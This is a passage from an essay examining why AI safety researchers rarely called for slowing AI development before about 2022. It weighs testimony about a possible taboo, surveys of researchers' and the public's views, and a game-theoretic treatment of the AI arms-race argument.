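He also guessed that staff at DeepMind and OpenAI saw making AI more capable and making it safe as complementary, like building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing. People who sincerely believed this would have had no view to suppress. A reply to Astral Codex Ten proposed a deeper reason for the closeness: both groups wanted a technological utopia and saw AI as the best tool for building it, whereas Exxon and Greenpeace do not want the same future. But someone who wants a utopia and expects AI to kill everyone first has good reason to delay AI, so the shared goal explains a distaste for opposing technology better than it explains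 a decision not to oppose AI.

People were already arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum about social pressure. Agrippa raised the subject in *Agrippa's Shortform* after meeting yet another researcher who worked on making AI more capable, this time at a fellowship for effective altruists run by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One participant was "enormously glad" that DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety-conscious people and thought ostracising them would be a huge error. Another agreed that having people on the inside seemed useful but could not imagine what a well-meaning physicist in the Manhattan Project could have done to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Somebody also asked whether ostracism could work when the people building AI so outnumbered those worried about it.

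Affection and strategy are hard to separate in these accounts. Grace summarizes Alexander as arguing that friendship with people in the companies helps ensure that the companies take safety seriously, and is also lovely for its own sake. A researcher who kept quiet at a party to protect such a friendship might not have known which motive mattered more.

### Grace's reasons and motives

Grace published her essay in December 2022, after many months of talking to people about slowing AI and collecting their objections. She repeated Alexander's reasons about arms races, the difficulty of coordination and the friendship of AI researchers, and added seven that she had heard elsewhere. Some people doubted that slowing AI was possible. It seemed absurd to them to hope to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone the public, and they did not expect regulators to understand a technology that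 did not exist yet.

Other objections were about whether slowing AI was worth doing. A delay might mean only that everyone died a few years later. Faster progress might be safer if it was also smoother, or if safety research was best done just before dangerous systems arrived. In the second case, the right plan was to get close to those systems quickly and then stop. Advanced AI might reduce other risks by more than the risk it added. Some ways of slowing down might not be worth the sacrifice, because safety researchers learned a lot by working on AI and could push companies towards safer choices from inside. Some people asked whether she meant to do without powerful AI until the Sun swallowed the Earth.

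Most of these reasons appear in texts written before 2022, which suggests that people did not invent them that year to excuse earlier behaviour.

| Reason people gave in 2022 | Earlier written version |
|---|---|
| Reckless developers would overtake careful ones | Shulman, 2011, on countries with the lowest estimates of the danger |
| Too many people would have to agree | Yudkowsky, 2008; Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013 |
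| A campaign would alienate AI researchers | Effective Altruism Forum comments, 2016; Yudkowsky's chat, 2021 |
| Everyone would die anyway, a little later | Yudkowsky's chat, 2021 |
| Slower progress might be more dangerous | Effective Altruism Forum reply, 2016 |
| AI would reduce other dangers | Yudkowsky, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 |
| Humanity cannot do without advanced AI for ever | MIRI's 2018 update; Russell, 2019 |

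The match is evidence that some people had reasons before 2022. It doesn't show that everyone who repeated a reason to Grace had examined it, because some could have read Yudkowsky or Bostrom and taken their word for it. Grace had the impression that people she argued with in person tended to move towards her view. This may mean their views had never been challenged much, although people who talk to a friend for months can also change their minds for reasons other than the argument.

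Grace then listed motives that she thought people would be less willing to defend. Some hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI could do for them. A delay of a few decades would matter very little to later generations, but people now alive could die just before diseases and ageing became curable. Bostrom had acknowledged the same selfish motive in 2014. Others loved technology and found it painful to look like Luddites, or were fascinated by the problem of building a mind and wanted to help solve it.

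Grace also thought people disliked the conflict involved in calling for slower AI, because they felt they needed a stronger justification for getting in the way of someone else's project than for working on their own. She thought the phrase "slow down AI" made some people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the subject before considering less dramatic options, such as lobbying companies to agree on when to pause a release. The comments about the Unabomber under lc's post suggest she was right about at least a few people. One of lc's readers gave a motive that Grace had left out. This person had spent hundreds of hours reading about AI risk without being able to change anything, and wanted the satisfaction of saying "told you so".

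Grace also suspected that people who worried about AI tended to treat any nonzero force as overwhelming. They counted a delay that could not last forever as no delay, and a regulation that would miss one dangerous project as worthless. She admitted that her description might be unfair. Older texts give it some support, since Yudkowsky in 2008 and Sotala and Yampolskiy in 2013 were firmest about total or permanent halts.

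Grace's list of motives mixes what people told her with what she inferred about them. She introduced it as a list of motives that had come up at least once in conversation "or that seem to be going on", and did not separate the two kinds. Someone who says he hopes AI will cure ageing in time for him is giving evidence about himself, whereas Grace is interpreting other people when she says that they wince.

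Grace agreed with lc that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo", which might explain much of the lack of discussion but "still calls for its own explanation". She suggested that people had come to think of slowing AI as essentially antisocial, and that worries about seeming uncooperative played a part. If so, the taboo may have begun as sensible advice not to antagonise AI researchers. Colleagues may then have passed it on until, after a few years, newcomers knew only that the subject was awkward.

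Grace warned that she had seen only one corner of the community, and she was not sure that the reasons and motives she gave fully explained the silence. Her agreement with lc is not entirely independent support for a taboo. lc had learned of it informally from people the post does not name, and Grace borrowed the word "taboo" from lc, although she was also describing her own experience.

### Brundage's reply

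Miles Brundage, who also wrote *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, agreed with many of Grace's points but thought they did not fit her title. In his view, she had grouped together very different things, many of them already happening, such as cutting investment in computing power, restricting access to it, moving people into safety research, releasing systems more cautiously and raising the alarm. He wanted to use "slowing down AI" only for reducing the rate at which the world's most capable or average systems improve, whether or not anyone releases them.

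Someone asked whether cautious release would slow progress anyway, by leaving companies with less revenue to reinvest. Brundage answered that the connection was loose. He said computing had become cheaper mostly for other reasons, including demand from video games, and much of DeepMind's value to Google came from narrower uses such as speech synthesis. He allowed that this might be changing as more companies released powerful language models. For the moment, he thought safety depended more on good ideas and people to carry them out than on companies giving up speed, so companies could show much more restraint without compromising their interests very much.

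Brundage worked at OpenAI and had earlier spent two years at the Future of Humanity Institute. An OpenAI employee has an obvious interest in the view that restraint is already under way and need not hurt the company. But he also agreed that there was relatively little work on slowing AI in his stricter sense. That concession supports Grace's central observation, and it carries weight because it did not help his employer and he was better placed than most to know. His objection to her definition is also fair, since some people she thought were avoiding the subject may have believed they were working on it.

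In an argument about race and the reputation of effective altruism, Brundage wrote that the best amount of self-censorship is "non-zero", and that people should sometimes hold back things they believe because of the social effects of saying them. He thought such restraint had helped the civil rights and gay rights movements, because people changed how they acted before everyone's beliefs caught up. He did not apply this to slowing AI, but it shows that a member of the community could regard self-censorship as good judgment. Evidence that someone censored themselves therefore would not settle whether they had thought about it.

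### An accusation of lying

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, accused the AI safety community of dishonesty. Leahy had earlier helped to found EleutherAI, the group that lc confronted. The two men had been talking to researchers, investors and politicians about a moratorium, and said that too many gave the same explanation for not supporting one publicly. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people said that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but was infeasible, so they advocated something feasible. They also said that asking for too much would make others take them less seriously, so they chose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

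Leahy and Alfour called this lying, arguing that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying whatever the motive. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company sets out the safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models. They said that many safety researchers praised these policies in public but privately believed that a saner world would stop all progress towards AGI. They singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence". Because researchers hid this belief, Leahy and Alfour said, others had repeatedly told them that they were a minority and that most of the community thought there was an acceptable way to continue.

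Leahy and Alfour thought each person who hid the belief that AI progress should stop made honesty harder for the next. They argued that anyone who complained that the Overton window left no room to speak was helping to keep it narrow. This is close to Granovetter's model, in which everyone waits for somebody else to act. Leahy and Alfour proposed that the most influential people act together. They imagined leading funders and research groups announcing that progress should stop, safety staff at the AI companies repeating it, and the companies' leaders then admitting that they agreed.

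The commenter who wrote the most popular reply objected to the word "lying", saying that most people would call what the two men described misleading, or at worst a lie by omission. The commenter also denied that it is dishonest to campaign for one's second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour might campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and would be dishonest only if they misrepresented their preference. Similarly, a person could believe that a perfect society would pause and still think responsible scaling policies were worth supporting in this one.

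Another participant complained that this was typical of the community, which criticised the wording of unpopular arguments to avoid engaging with them. The commenter who had criticised the wording replied that the argument relied heavily on it, and that they had not addressed the substance because they had nothing valuable to add. Someone else agreed that effective altruists sometimes dismissed unpopular ideas unfairly but thought the criticism was reasonable in this case.

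The minimum-wage example is a better defense against the charge of lying than against the complaint about misrepresentation. If politicians hear only the request for $15, they will conclude that nobody serious wants $20, even though every campaigner has told the truth. Leahy and Alfour said they had run into this problem.

Someone could also believe that a saner world would stop AI development without believing that they should campaign for a stop. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion wrote that someone might think a sane world would treat large AI training runs more aggressively than it treats new nuclear weapons programmes, yet expect real governments to make matters worse if they got involved. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is close to the public statement that Leahy and Alfour wanted. It says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably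 hold back AI's capabilities a good deal, even though people alive today would wait longer for the benefits. It then says that the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and which forms are desirable.

Their evidence is second-hand. They did not say how many people had given them this explanation, and apart from Christiano they mostly referred to organisations or to unnamed "people". They also wanted a moratorium, and it was more encouraging to think that colleagues who didn't support one secretly agreed with them than that those colleagues really disagreed. Still, others described something similar about themselves. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Richard Ngo wrote, while arguing with supporters of public campaigning about AI's risks, that he too would like AI development to go more slowly. He thought the two sides disagreed much more about "vibes and culture" than about substance.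 LessWrong (Curated & Popular)'s *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) repeated the charge, saying that many people who joined AI companies to make them safer thought the companies were in a race unacceptably likely to end in disaster, and could keep their political capital by not saying so.

If these descriptions are right, neither of the two main interpretations fits such people neatly. They had thought about slowing AI, which a taboo would have discouraged, and they wanted it, which many of the older written arguments did not support. They censored themselves because they expected to lose influence by speaking, and they said so in private. But these descriptions concern 2023 and later, when a public letter had called for a pause. Researchers may have reasoned the same way in 2018, but they would have had to start a campaign rather than join an existing one.

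### Whose testimony this is

The people who say there was a taboo mostly wanted more talk of slowing AI. lc, Grace, and Leahy and Alfour all look better if the rest of the community had failed to think. People who had kept quiet have the opposite interest, because they look better if they had a strategy than if they were embarrassed. The most credible accounts are therefore the ones that do little to flatter the people giving them. The commenter who had argued against bans now wanted a campaign and could easily have blamed a taboo for coming to it late, but insisted that there had been none. The commenter who described a flinch admitted that a feeling they could not justify had governed them. Both should be believed about their own experience, but they could not know much about other people's.

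Almost all of this testimony comes from people who were active on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 or later and felt strongly enough to write. It probably omits anyone who considered slowing AI in 2016 and left the field because they found the silence intolerable. It also includes nothing from several people whose silence mattered most, such as Bostrom and Holden Karnofsky, who led much of the movement's spending on AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Also missing is David Krueger, an academic AI researcher with a long-standing interest in extinction risk, who could have described how the subject looked from a university department.

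Yudkowsky is easier to judge, because the transcript of the September 2021 chat records his objections to a public campaign before he changed his public position. By 2023, Leahy and Alfour were citing him and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares as the clearest public voices for stopping. The transcript is better evidence of his reasons than any later explanation from him, because in 2021 he had no change of mind to account for.

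According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI put tighter limits on what employees could publish and post from around 2022, as they began to sell products and compete harder with each other. Communications teams could delay even careful research if it might alarm the public or help a competitor. Many of the people best placed to explain the silence therefore became less free to speak just as others started asking about it. These restrictions can't explain much of the silence before 2022. If safety researchers at DeepMind said nothing about slowing AI in 2017, they were probably responding to something less formal.

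One remark does record self-censorship as it happened. In a comment on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a LessWrong user said that a strategic suggestion kept coming to mind which seemed obviously correct but was unpopular both with machine-learning researchers and on LessWrong. The commenter decided to "just not say it" because they lacked the social capital to take the risk. They never named the suggestion, which may or may not have been to slow AI down.

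### Memory after opinions have moved

In June 2026 Holly Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* offered a theory of why recollections like these may be wrong. Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, argued that most people compare themselves with those around them instead of working out what is acceptable from first principles. They remember the comparison as a trait, such as being more progressive than average. When they later try to recall their past view on an issue, they apply that trait to today's standards and conclude that they were always slightly ahead of those standards.

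Her main example was gay marriage. She remembered almost no adults around her supporting it in 2000, and thought most of those adults now sincerely believe it never bothered them. This account of memory is plausible, but her evidence was mostly her own memories, and she considered herself unusually good at remembering how she and others used to feel. She also mentioned a tweet by a teenager who had not realised gay marriage had been illegal in his lifetime, but said she could not find it again.

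If Elmore is right, the error would make a taboo look more likely than it was. Someone who thought in 2017 that slowing AI was silly, but who supports it now, would tend to remember having always favoured it, and would naturally attribute their silence to social pressure. If enough people misremembered in this way, they could produce a convincing history of private agreement that never existed. A comment under lc's post shows an early sign of the same drift. After Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for AI development to stop, a reader returned to the post, described it as "blindingly obvious" and said that it had been outside the Overton window for too long, although in April 2022 people had been arguing over whether it was a good idea at all.

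Social pressure may also have reversed. One effective altruist who opposes slowing AI has complained that slowdown advocacy became a "sacred" value in the movement and that disagreeing with it provokes a backlash. If that is even partly true, people who now say they always privately wanted a slowdown are telling their audience what it would like to hear, and preference falsification can affect their accounts of the past.

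People who still defend their silence can misremember too. Someone who stayed quiet in 2017 out of vague awkwardness, and who first encountered Alexander's arguments in 2022, might now sincerely recall having been persuaded by them five years earlier. Such a false memory is hard to rule out because the older texts show that the arguments were already available in 2017.

Elmore's own recollections about AI start in 2023. When she began organising PauseAI US, she asked AI safety experts in Berkeley what they thought of a pause, because the idea had polled well after the Future of Life Institute's letter. They told her a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. They said the public might agree with a pollster but did not care much about the issue, and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. She also remembered experts treating technological progress as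 inevitable, and some people arguing that regulating AI would be wrong as well as futile.

She presented these answers as a failure of imagination. But people gave them openly, even though they could have expected a campaigner to dislike them, and none of the experts in her account seems to have objected to the question. Most of the answers resemble the shared premises in the older texts, especially Bostrom's view that the speed of progress is very hard to change. She spoke to the experts after the letter had made a pause a public issue, so her account can't show whether they would have answered her in 2018 or been uncomfortable with the question.

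## What surveys reveal about private opinion

Survey answers recorded in 2017 can't shift the way memories of that year can. An anonymous survey would also come close to Kuran's secret ballot. If slowing AI was taboo, such a survey should have found more support for it than safety researchers voiced. If there was also pluralistic ignorance, it should have found more support than they expected of one another. No known survey between 2015 and 2021 asked AI safety researchers whether they wanted AI to slow down, or what they thought their colleagues would answer.

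Existing surveys cover AI safety researchers, AI researchers in general (most of whom do not work on safety), and the public. Only surveys of safety researchers can show whether they were hiding their views.

### Safety researchers before ChatGPT

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey about the level of existential risk from AI to roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021), 44 responded.

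Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 per cent of his colleagues at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, DeepMind and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley would see more than a 10 per cent chance that unsolved safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. He reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* that only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (about 58 per cent) gave a probability that high on a similar question. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also came to doubt his original claim. The sample is tiny, and his prediction would have held if five more of the 19 had answered the same way. Still, Bensinger knew the community well and seems to have overestimated how worried his colleagues were.

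Even anonymous answers may not have been entirely frank. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled taking a survey of alignment and strategy researchers that a scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute ran in August 2020. They felt "a little uneasy" about giving their genuine probabilities, which might make them or the community seem weird, but gave them anyway. They had also noticed that in two conversations they unintentionally gave unusually low chances of transformative AI arriving within ten years. This is one person's experience and it concerned forecasts, but a researcher who hesitated to state the likelihood of a catastrophe in an anonymous survey might also have hesitated to say there that AI should slow down.

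The think tank Rethink Priorities ran a larger survey, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Räuker and Aird approached 229 people they thought knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which were more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but broader than a single project. They also described how they thought humanity could get through the development of transformative AI safely.

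The Rethink Priorities survey was a good opportunity to ask about slowing AI. Stein-Perlman's reading list, *Slowing AI*, cites only one of the survey's 53 goals, shifting publication norms towards "don't always publish everything right away". That could slow AI in Grace's sense without using the phrase, and she suspected people preferred to discuss it that way. If another goal had mentioned slowing AI outright, Stein-Perlman would probably have listed it too, though he may have overlooked one. One of the survey's authors later wrote that readers might notice "some odd omissions" because the survey predated ChatGPT.

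Rethink Priorities left the results out of its public announcement in March 2023. Readers had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because one author had changed their mind about the risks and partly because so many people had requested access that the folder reached its limit. This supports the claim that people in AI governance kept strategic material private, even when it summarized their colleagues' opinions.

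### A majority for slowing down in 2024

The first clear figure on slowing AI came in 2024 from AE Studio, which does alignment research itself. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that more than 60 per cent of the roughly 125 alignment researchers surveyed agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development".

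According to its longer write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 per cent said they led an alignment organisation or helped to lead one. Some were therefore insiders with something to lose, but the sample was self-selected, and alignment researchers who ignore the forums may think differently.

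Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at between 40 and 60 per cent. AI Impacts asked AI researchers a very similar question in 2023, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The organisers of the Harvard event thought the gap was probably due in part to self-selection, along with changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

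A reader also complained that AE Studio's question combined a pause with a slowdown, and Berg conceded that the answers could not show which of the two people supported. He said the aim had been to find out whether researchers thought the current rapid progress was acceptable. A respondent could also have wanted AI to slow down without being willing to campaign for it, perhaps because they thought, as Alexander did, that attacking the companies would backfire.

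Some safety experts thought pause advocacy was a mistake. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), experts' common criticisms of the safety movement included "advocating for an unhelpful pause to AI development". Other common criticisms included that the movement had ignored policy in the past, had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and had too little independent thought. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion and did not claim they represented the movement. But the list shows that people could regret the neglect of policy without wanting a campaign for a pause.

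A later survey gave respondents more choice about pace. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when, if ever, people should build AGI, with four options: never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". That suggests they wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban, but there were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field's averages for their answers to nine other statements are all multiples of one-seventh, so perhaps only seven of them completed that part.

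A single percentage for "safety researchers" also depends on how many respondents come from each part of the field, and averaging groups with different views could produce a moderate figure that describes none of them. In a discussion of *Survey of AI safety*, a commenter objected to drawing conclusions from a survey taken at a summit on existential risk. The commenter listed several groups with distinct outlooks, including those around MIRI, Pause AI and Anthropic, and thought the Anthropic group was more favourable to racing than most effective altruists.

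By August 2025, slowing AI had become an ordinary enough topic for an open poll on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), users voted on the statement "We should slow AI down" and explained their votes under their usernames. One user's view was closest to making progress very slow through heavy regulation. Because users knew others could see who they were, the poll is better evidence of what people were willing to say in 2025 than of what they privately thought.

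### Reading the answers backwards

Only about 40 per cent of the 125 respondents to AE Studio's survey had been in the field for two years or more, so its result does not show whether most safety researchers had wanted a slowdown all along. About 50 respondents had arrived by the spring of 2022, and about 75 came later. Support of 60 per cent also amounts to 75 people, so nearly all of it could in principle have come from the later arrivals. That is very unlikely, but the total alone is weak evidence of the earlier group's views. AE Studio released its anonymised data, so anyone could compare the two groups, although its write-up does not.

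Even the older members may have changed their minds. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so we can see how fast opinions moved in a neighbouring group. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined each survey's answers into a single forecast of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. If safety researchers' opinions changed anything like as abruptly, their answers from 2024 are a poor guide to what they thought in 2017.

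The later surveys can show that people could want slower AI while working in AI safety, including at AI companies, but not whether they had already wanted it earlier and kept quiet. Finding that out would have required asking the same people before 2022, or at least asking longtime members of the field in 2024 whether they had held a view they did not voice. Memory could have distorted the answers given in 2024.

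### How well safety researchers knew one another

AE Studio asked respondents for their own views on various topics and then what they thought the community believed, which is close to what a test of pluralistic ignorance needs. Alignment researchers were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, but they misjudged their colleagues' views on several broader questions. They thought the community expected AGI within five years, but most members did not. They also thought the community saw making AI safer and making it more capable as incompatible, when members leaned fairly strongly towards seeing the two as compatible. Finally, they underestimated how optimistic their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

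In each case, respondents thought their colleagues were more alarmed or stricter than they actually were, and Bensinger's prediction erred in the same direction. Someone who keeps quiet about slowing AI because of pluralistic ignorance makes the opposite mistake and underestimates how much colleagues worry about the pace of AI. The pattern therefore counts against pluralistic ignorance in 2024, though by then some of the best-known people in the field had been publicly calling for a halt for about a year. In 2017 the most vocal people were asking for research, so researchers could have underestimated their colleagues' worry then.

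AE Studio did not report how many colleagues its respondents thought would support a pause. Its researchers said that respondents' mistaken predictions surprised them more than anything else, so they would probably have mentioned a large error on such a prominent question. The omission is weak evidence that there was no large error.

These comparisons also assume that the sample resembles the community whose views respondents were predicting. AE Studio ran a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists, who rated AI risk as less promising than they expected the movement to rate it. A critic with much larger samples commented on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that highly engaged effective altruists do prioritise long-term risks, while less engaged ones favour causes such as global poverty. If AE Studio's volunteers were unlike the people who set the movement's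 direction, they may have predicted those people's opinions fairly well and only appeared mistaken. The same could be true of the alignment researchers.

### AI researchers in general

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test of whether researchers misjudge their peers' opinions. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of their peers would agree. The results cover 327 people, about 5 per cent of those who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

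| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | About right |

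The first two rows show a research community that doubted the direction of its own field more than its members realised. Michael and colleagues suggest that young researchers who misjudge their peers in this way may avoid topics they think are important. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made larger errors on average (20.9 points) than those who were only slightly confident (18.5 points). This is a reason to be cautious about confident claims of what the AI safety community privately thought.

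However, people can object to scaling without fearing it. Respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern. The survey had no question about slowing AI. The closest question was about regulation, and the average prediction of how many peers would agree was accurate, although 31 per cent of respondents expected no more than a fifth to do so.

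Thirty-six per cent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have agreed with a milder comparison. The sample leaned towards Americans and Twitter users, so the true share may differ. But safety researchers who feared in 2022 that AI researchers would find any talk of catastrophe absurd were probably too pessimistic, at least about this branch of the field.

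The only large survey to ask AI researchers directly about pace came after the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The mean estimate on the version that the Harvard organisers later adapted was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

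By 2023, AI researchers were divided over slowing AI rather than uniformly hostile to it. Since its 2015 open letter, the safety community had largely kept to the consensus position of calling for more safety research.

### The public

Americans were much less divided than AI researchers. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in a nationally representative survey in 2023, 49 per cent thought AI development was too fast, 2.5 per cent thought it was too slow, and 19 per cent were unsure. A post in LessWrong's index on slowing AI reports another American survey from the same year, in which 69 per cent supported a six-month pause and 46 per cent were concerned about extinction from AI.

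A safety researcher who stayed quiet in 2023 because they expected the public to find a pause extreme would have been wrong, judging by the polls. But ChatGPT had made AI a common topic by then, and people asked the same question in 2017 might have been mostly indifferent. Neither result measures how much people cared, and the experts who spoke to Elmore had doubted that they cared much.

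## Whether the stated reasons hold up

The quality of the reasons researchers gave for not calling for slower AI can't show what kept them quiet, because people can use a sound argument as a rationalisation or sincerely believe a poor one. It can show roughly how closely they had examined those reasons. If people repeated an argument for years despite a flaw that a worried and numerate person could find in an afternoon, they probably never checked it carefully. But if the flaw came to light only through an experiment in 2022, missing it in 2016 doesn't suggest carelessness.

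In her December 2022 essay, Grace responded to most of these reasons, and many readers replied. She mainly wanted people to think about slowing AI, and only tentatively guessed that trying to slow it was a good idea.

### The race to build first

Alexander's main worry was that if careful developers slowed down, careless ones would build superintelligence first, a situation often called an arms race. Grace pointed out that an arms race has a definite structure in game theory, and that AI has that structure only if the danger is fairly low.

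In her basic arms race, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If both build, neither takes anything and each has wasted 1 unit. A player always does better by building, ending with 9 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the other builds.

Grace then supposed that building might destroy everything. With probability p, any building by either player costs both of them 10 units, and otherwise the ordinary arms race applies. A lone builder still pays the 1 unit, so the expected payoff is

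−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p.

If both build, each expects −1 − 10p. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 whatever happens, either to the rival or in the disaster. At p = 0.5, a player's expected payoffs are:

| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player therefore does best by copying the other. Grace worked through only this case and the two extremes, but the general result follows from her payoffs. If the other player holds back, building is better only when 9 − 20p is above 0, or p is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better only when −1 − 10p is above −10, or p is below 0.9. So a player should always build when p is below 0.45, copy the other player when p is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never build when p is above 0.9.

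In the middle range, a player's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other not to build. If the other player will build with probability q, the same payoffs make building worthwhile when q is greater than 2 − 0.9/p. At p = 0.5, a player should build if it thinks the chance of its rival building is above 20 per cent, and at p = 0.75 the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Convincing both sides that AI is dangerous therefore makes restraint much easier to sustain, even if neither side becomes more trustworthy.

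Grace made up the payoffs, and made extinction no worse than losing to a rival. Under the resulting thresholds, someone who thought AI almost certain to kill everyone had no reason to want to win the race, while someone who accepted Ord's 10 per cent should always have raced. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to 9/110, or about 0.08, while the upper one stays at 0.9. Someone who accepts Ord's figure should then copy the other player. Effective altruists who cared about all future generations would have put the loss even higher.

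Some of Grace's friends answered that if a rival would use a safe superintelligence to lock in foolish values forever, losing the race could also waste most of the future, so even a small chance of surviving would make it worth trying to win. In the game, this raises the stakes of losing to 100 as well, which moves the lower threshold back up to about 0.5. Grace doubted that foreign values were much worse than local ones, since any human beings with such intelligence might build a similarly good world. Whether to race therefore depends heavily on how bad a rival's success would be compared with extinction. Alexander prompts readers to make this comparison with his hypothetical choice between developers and dates, but he doesn't make it himself.

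The game leaves out a lot. A safe AI only moves resources from one player to the other, and creates no new benefits such as cures for disease. There are only two players and one round, and neither player can choose to build slowly. The players also agree on p, while real developers don't. Suppose a cautious player puts the risk at 0.7 and faces a rival who puts it at 0.2. The rival will build regardless, so the cautious player expects −8 from building and −10 from holding back, and should also build. Shulman raised this worry in 2011 about the countries with the lowest estimates of the danger. Grace accepted that holding back makes little sense when a mistaken rival is racing anyway, unless one also tries to talk to the rival.

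One reader argued that developers usually choose whether to make a system slightly better than the last one, not whether to build AGI or nothing. Each step usually brings in money and harms nobody, but no one knows which will be fatal. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can take it unless somebody has the power to stop it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it makes voluntary restraint look less promising than it does in Grace's two-player game.

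Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and the loser's safety research partly helps the winner. In one example, an unsafe AGI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying everything and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and has a 5 per cent chance of mishandling even a safe AGI. The careful side has an even chance of winning if it also puts no effort into safety. If it puts all its effort into safety, it is sure to lose, but its research makes the rival's AGI half as safe as it could be.

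A simplified calculation shows why she thought the careful side should choose safety. It counts only excellent futures and assumes that an unsafe AGI produces one in the remaining 86 per cent of cases. If neither side works on safety, the chance of an excellent future is 86 per cent whoever wins. If the careful side devotes itself to safety, the chance is 90.5 per cent, halfway between 86 and 95. She thought most people would say that the careful side should race in this situation. The result relies on the rival using other people's safety research, which her friends also doubted, and she admitted that the models probably weren't very good.

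This doesn't refute the race argument, but it does show that the argument requires estimates of the danger and of how bad the rival would be, and some view of what the rival believes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had built a more sophisticated model in 2013, but every team in it was already racing and could choose only how carefully to do so. Working out when a player should stay out altogether takes a few lines of algebra, which a community full of mathematicians could have done years before Grace drew her tables. So many people treated the race as decisive in 2022 without this analysis that they seem to have adopted the conclusion from others.

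### The double standard

Grace's sharpest criticism was that people had worked on alignment for about fifteen years despite its enormous difficulty, yet treated difficulty as a decisive reason against coordinating to slow AI. She wrote that if they had given up on alignment as quickly, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and quit.

Difficulty alone can't justify accepting one plan and dismissing the other, but several other differences between them might.

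The oldest stated reason is Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a small group can do research alone, whereas halting a technology requires nearly everyone to cooperate. The difference is real, but it matters more for a permanent halt than for a delay. The argument also makes alignment sound more self-contained than it was. A group that solved alignment would still have had to persuade every other developer to use the solution, or else attempt the ambitious plan of building superintelligence before any of them.

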